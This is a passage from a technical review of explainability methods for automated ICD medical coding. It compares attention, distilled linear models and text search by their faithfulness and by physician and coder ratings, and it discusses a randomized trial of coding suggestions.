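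A developer who chooses a method by its F1 on MDACE never sees how convincing its highlights are when the code is wrong.

There is some evidence that such highlights could mislead people. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kayser and others in which incorrect explanations persuaded physicians to accept an incorrect diagnosis. Beckh and colleagues also warn that explanations can lead coders to trust a system too much, or to reject it when they should not.

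Edin and colleagues still want highlights to be plausible. They recommend making attribution methods more faithful while training models to rely on the evidence people would use. Faithful highlights would then become plausible as the model improved, and would look wrong when the model made a mistake.

### The case for showing the justifying passage

A coder has to decide whether the record supports a code, regardless of why the model assigned it. If the discharge diagnoses include hypertension, an auditor would accept that as proof of I10 and wouldn't need a drug name, even if the model had relied on one.

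Highlights that don't come from the classifier can still save a coder from searching the record. The passages that Gemini 2-Flash selected for Li and colleagues matched human evidence far better than PLM-ICD's attention did. But they cannot explain PLM-ICD's predictions, because Gemini had no access to PLM-ICD's calculations.

The argument holds as long as the coder reads the passage in context and chooses the code from the record, because a bad highlight then wastes time but does not lead to a wrong code. The argument is weaker if coders have only a few seconds per code, or if the screen presents the passage as the model's reason.

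The software must also be able to report that no passage supports a code. Li and colleagues asked Gemini for text supporting codes that the hospital had already assigned. If a coding tool made the same request for a wrong code, the language model might return the closest passage, such as a mention of the mother's hypertension. MedicalBench includes codes that the record does not support, so researchers could use it to measure how often this happens.

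Faithfulness matters more to someone who has to judge the model itself, such as a developer looking for shortcuts or a hospital deciding whether to let some codes through without review. Current attribution scores can help identify words to investigate, but they are weak proof because the methods differ and there are doubts about the tests. If the scores highlighted "lisinopril", a more direct test would be to mask the word in a sample of records and run the model again.

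A coding tool could show the passage that justifies a code and also check whether the model depends on it. The tool would mask the passage and any repetitions of it, then run the model again. If the probability of the code hardly changed, the tool could warn the coder that the model had probably relied on something else.

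## Ratings by clinicians and professional coders

Overlap with marked evidence is only an indirect measure of how convincing people find a highlight. A few studies instead asked clinicians or coders to rate short passages. In the largest, professional coders accepted 62% of the passages selected using a transformer's attention weights. No known trial has tested the same coders with and without attribution highlights, so the effect on their speed and accuracy is unknown.

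### A physician's ratings of CAML

Mullenbach et al. (2018) introduced CAML, a convolutional model that gives each code its own attention weights, in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. They drew 100 predicted codes at random from the MIMIC-III test set and, for each code, showed one physician a passage from each of four methods. Each passage contained the four consecutive words that the method scored highest, plus five words on either side. The physician, who did not know which method had chosen each passage, marked every passage that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

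One method used CAML's attention weights. Two others used the learned weights of simpler classifiers, a convolutional network without attention and a logistic regression on single words. The fourth was a text search for the words most similar to the code's official description:

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Text search for the code description | 48 | 20 |
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
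| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

With 100 codes, each count in the first column has a standard error of about 5, so the gaps between the top three methods are weak evidence of a real difference. The text search also had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where no passage shared a word with the code's description, about 12% of the code assignments in the test set.

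The physician accepted passages from the text search as often as CAML's, even though the text search does not use the coding model and so cannot show what the model relied on. Such ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

Attention did better than the text search where the record and the code's description use different words. For the code "Foreign body in main bronchus", attention selected a passage about a large mucus plug seen during a bronchoscopy, and the physician rated this highly informative. The text search selected "help your body maintain your blood pressure", which shares the word "body" with the description.

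### Linear models that imitate a coding model

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, explained complex coding models by training simple ones to imitate them. An earlier version of the work appeared in 2021. The technique is called knowledge distillation. The coding model is the teacher, and each code gets its own student, a linear model that adds up one weight for every word in the record:

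log *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**) ≈ *b<sub>j</sub>* + Σ<sub>*w*</sub> β<sub>*jw*</sub> *n<sub>w</sub>*(**x**)

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the teacher's probability for code *j*, and *n<sub>w</sub>* is the number of times word *w* occurs. The student learns *b<sub>j</sub>* and the weights β<sub>*jw*</sub>. Its training data does not include the codes that the hospital assigned. The explanation is the four consecutive words with the highest average weight.

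The method needs only the teacher's outputs, so it works on a vendor's model. A developer can also read a code's weights without looking at any record, and a large weight for "lisinopril" under I10 would suggest a shortcut. But a word has the same weight in every record, whatever its context.

To test faithfulness, the researchers compared the students' outputs with the teachers' on records held out from training. They used three teachers: DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the code descriptions; HAN, a recurrent network with attention; and TransICD, a transformer limited to the 50 most frequent codes. As a control, they used a logistic regression trained on the hospital's codes. The F1 scores below measure agreement with the codes that the teacher proposed:

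| Teacher | Rank correlation, student | Rank correlation, control | Micro-F1, student | Micro-F1, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.79 | 0.04 | 41.6 | 35.3 |
| HAN | 0.74 | 0.20 | 45.4 | 51.1 |
| TransICD | 0.84 | 0.59 | 59.2 | 58.0 |

The students ranked the outputs much as their teachers did, but often disagreed with them about which codes to propose. For HAN, the control agreed with the teacher about these codes better than the student did, although it had learned nothing from the teacher. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that student and teacher agree on a particular prediction before using the student to explain it.

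Even perfect agreement between the teacher and student models would not prove that they use the same words. If "hypertension" and "lisinopril" usually occur together, the teacher could rely on one and the student on the other, and their outputs would be almost identical.

The distillation study by Wood-Doughty's group assessed faithfulness, and Beckh and colleagues cite it as an example. Edin and colleagues' 2024 statement that no study of explainable medical coding had done so is therefore too strong. Wood-Doughty's group compared two models' outputs on unaltered records, whereas Edin's group masked the highest-scoring words and reran the coding model.

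### Simulated ratings

Wood-Doughty and colleagues also wanted to know how the physician in the CAML study would have rated the passages chosen by their student models. They obtained his ratings, but the file did not record which method had produced each passage. They rebuilt the methods as well as they could and matched the passages to them. This worked for 99 of the 100 codes but changed the counts considerably.

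They then trained a classifier to predict the ratings. It applies a logistic regression to 200 numbers representing the passage and 200 representing the code's description. When the researchers held out one passage at a time, its accuracy was 67.2%. When they held out all four passages for a code, accuracy fell to 60.6%. The physician had accepted about 45% of the passages, so a program that always answered "not informative" would have been right about 55% of the time.

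The classifier also failed to reproduce the order of the methods on the passages that the physician had rated. The table gives the number of passages accepted, out of 100 in the published column and 99 in the others:

| Method | Physician, as published | Physician, reconstructed | Classifier, one passage held out | Classifier, whole code held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 54 | 43 | 47 |
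| Text search | 48 | 48 | 40 | 41 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 43 | 49 | 47 |
| Convolutional network | 36 | 46 | 47 | 51 |

The convolutional network, which had the fewest acceptances in the published results, comes first in the last column.

Individual predictions show the same weakness. The classifier gave the passage about the mucus plug a probability of 0.38, below the cut-off of 0.45, although the physician had found it highly informative. For an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, it gave a higher probability to a passage about biliary stents and a colonic fistula (0.57) than to one that named a pseudoaneurysm of the hepatic artery (0.55).

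On new passages from the same records, the classifier accepted 52 of 99 from DR-CAML's student and 48 from DR-CAML itself. The researchers call the methods "essentially indistinguishable" after allowing for the classifier's uncertainty. The simulation would probably have missed a substantial difference, so it does not show that the students' explanations are as good as attention.

### Professional coders and lay raters

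In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) used human raters to compare attention with distilled linear models. The project came from AKASA, whose coding model, RAC, is a transformer that reads up to 4,096 tokens and uses each code's title to compute that code's attention weights. The linear models were like Wood-Doughty's, except that they were trained to match the teacher's logits instead of its log-probabilities. Their micro-F1 on coding was 46.0, compared with 58.6 for RAC and 27.2 for a logistic regression trained from scratch.

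The researchers selected 3,813 cases in the MIMIC-III test set where the attention-based model and the students had predicted the same code. For each, both methods supplied a 14-word passage in the same format as in the CAML study. Two people without coding experience and six certified coders, all internal annotators, rated every passage as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. They did not know which method had produced it:

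| Method and raters | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, lay raters | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 | 79.8% |
| Attention, professional coders | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 | 62.3% |
| Linear students, lay raters | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 | 57.3% |
| Linear students, professional coders | 145 | 212 | 3,456 | 9.4% |

The coders rejected more than a third of the passages selected by attention and nearly all of those selected by the student models. This casts further doubt on the simulated ratings, in which a student did as well as the attention model it imitated, although the two evaluations used different coding models.

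The lay raters accepted six times as many of the students' passages as the coders did. A passage full of medical terms can apparently look relevant to someone who doesn't know what a code requires. Even with attention, the two groups agreed on only 39% of the passages that at least one of them rated highly informative.

Kim and colleagues conclude that an accurate model with highlighted text still needs professional coders, because people without coding training judged the same text so differently from the coders. The ratings only partly support this. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to accept a code after reading the record, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare speed, staffing or accuracy with and without the system. They also report no measure of agreement among the six coders.

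The format of the passages may have made both methods look better than they were. In an example for dental caries, attention had selected "and right heart catheterization", and the student had selected "s p exploratory laparotomy" ("s p" is short for "status post"). Neither phrase concerns teeth, but both passages mentioned dental extractions because the five words added on one side included them. A rater could reasonably accept either passage even though the method had scored the wrong words highest.

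### What ratings catch and what they cost

Ratings avoid the main fault of span overlap, because a rater can accept valid evidence that the coder left unmarked. Raters can also judge highlights for wrongly proposed codes, which span overlap cannot score. Neither the CAML study nor Kim's group reported ratings for those codes separately.

However, raters who see only a short passage cannot tell what it leaves out. If a record has three pieces of evidence for a code, a passage with one of them can get the top rating, whereas span recall would be lower because the other two are missing. Raters also cannot always check the context, such as whether a diagnosis belongs to the patient or to a relative mentioned just outside the passage.

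The results also depend on who the raters are and what they compare. The physician in the CAML study saw four passages side by side, so Wood-Doughty and colleagues could not simply add a fifth method to his ratings later. The Swedish raters of LIME and SHAP answered different questions from those in either American study, so the ratings are not comparable.

Beckh and colleagues call expert rating an unsustainable way to evaluate explanations. Kim's two lay raters worked full-time for two weeks on 7,626 passages, or about 75 seconds per passage assuming a 40-hour week. At that speed, one person would need about 860 hours, more than 20 weeks, to rate the highlights of seven attribution methods on ten models for the 586 MDACE test cases. Marking spans takes a lot of work, but software can then score any number of methods against them with almost no extra work.

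Software could score all the highlights by overlap and pass only the apparent misses to professional coders, with enough of the record to judge them. This would be cheaper than having coders rate every highlight. Beckh and colleagues did part of this when they reviewed apparent misses, but without professional coders or the surrounding text.

### Coders working with suggested codes

Even if raters accept a passage, it may not help a coder work. The closest evidence on whether passages help comes from a randomized trial of code suggestions, *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2024). Their tool, Easy-ICD, combines a Swedish clinical BERT model with hand-built logic and suggests five to seven codes for a text. The paper does not mention highlighting evidence for them.

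Fifteen people from Norway and Sweden, most of them with more than five years of coding experience, each coded ten long and ten short Swedish discharge summaries. Nine coded the long ones by hand and the short ones with the tool, and the other six did the reverse:

| | Median time by hand | Median time with tool | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long summaries | 270 s | 121.5 s | 62% | 67% |
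| Short summaries | 101.5 s | 119 s | 60% | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds, or 46%, on long summaries, with a 95% confidence interval from 81 to 164 seconds. The difference in time on short summaries was not significant, and neither was the gain in accuracy on short or long summaries. For long summaries, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 11 points with the tool to a gain of 20.

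The interval for time is probably too narrow, because the trial compares nine people with six others at each length but the analysis treats their 150 summaries as independent. One unusually slow coder among the nine would account for ten of the 90 times recorded for coding by hand. The tool covered only diseases of the digestive system, so the participants had far fewer codes to choose from than in ordinary work.

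An earlier study had the opposite result. According to Chomutare and colleagues, Chen and others tested a BERT-based tool at a Taiwanese hospital in 2021 and found that the coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922 but that they saved hardly any time. Chomutare and colleagues suggest that differences in text length might explain some of the contrast, but the two trials also used different tools and coders.

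Neither result shows how often coders accept a wrong suggestion, which is the main risk if a highlight is convincing but unfaithful. The Easy-ICD software logged whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but the published results give only the participants' overall accuracy.

A trial of highlights would have to give coders the same suggested codes with and without highlights, and include enough wrong codes to measure the effect on mistakes. Suppose coders accept 20% of wrong codes without highlights and 30% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 290 wrong codes in each condition, and more if some coders are more trusting than others.
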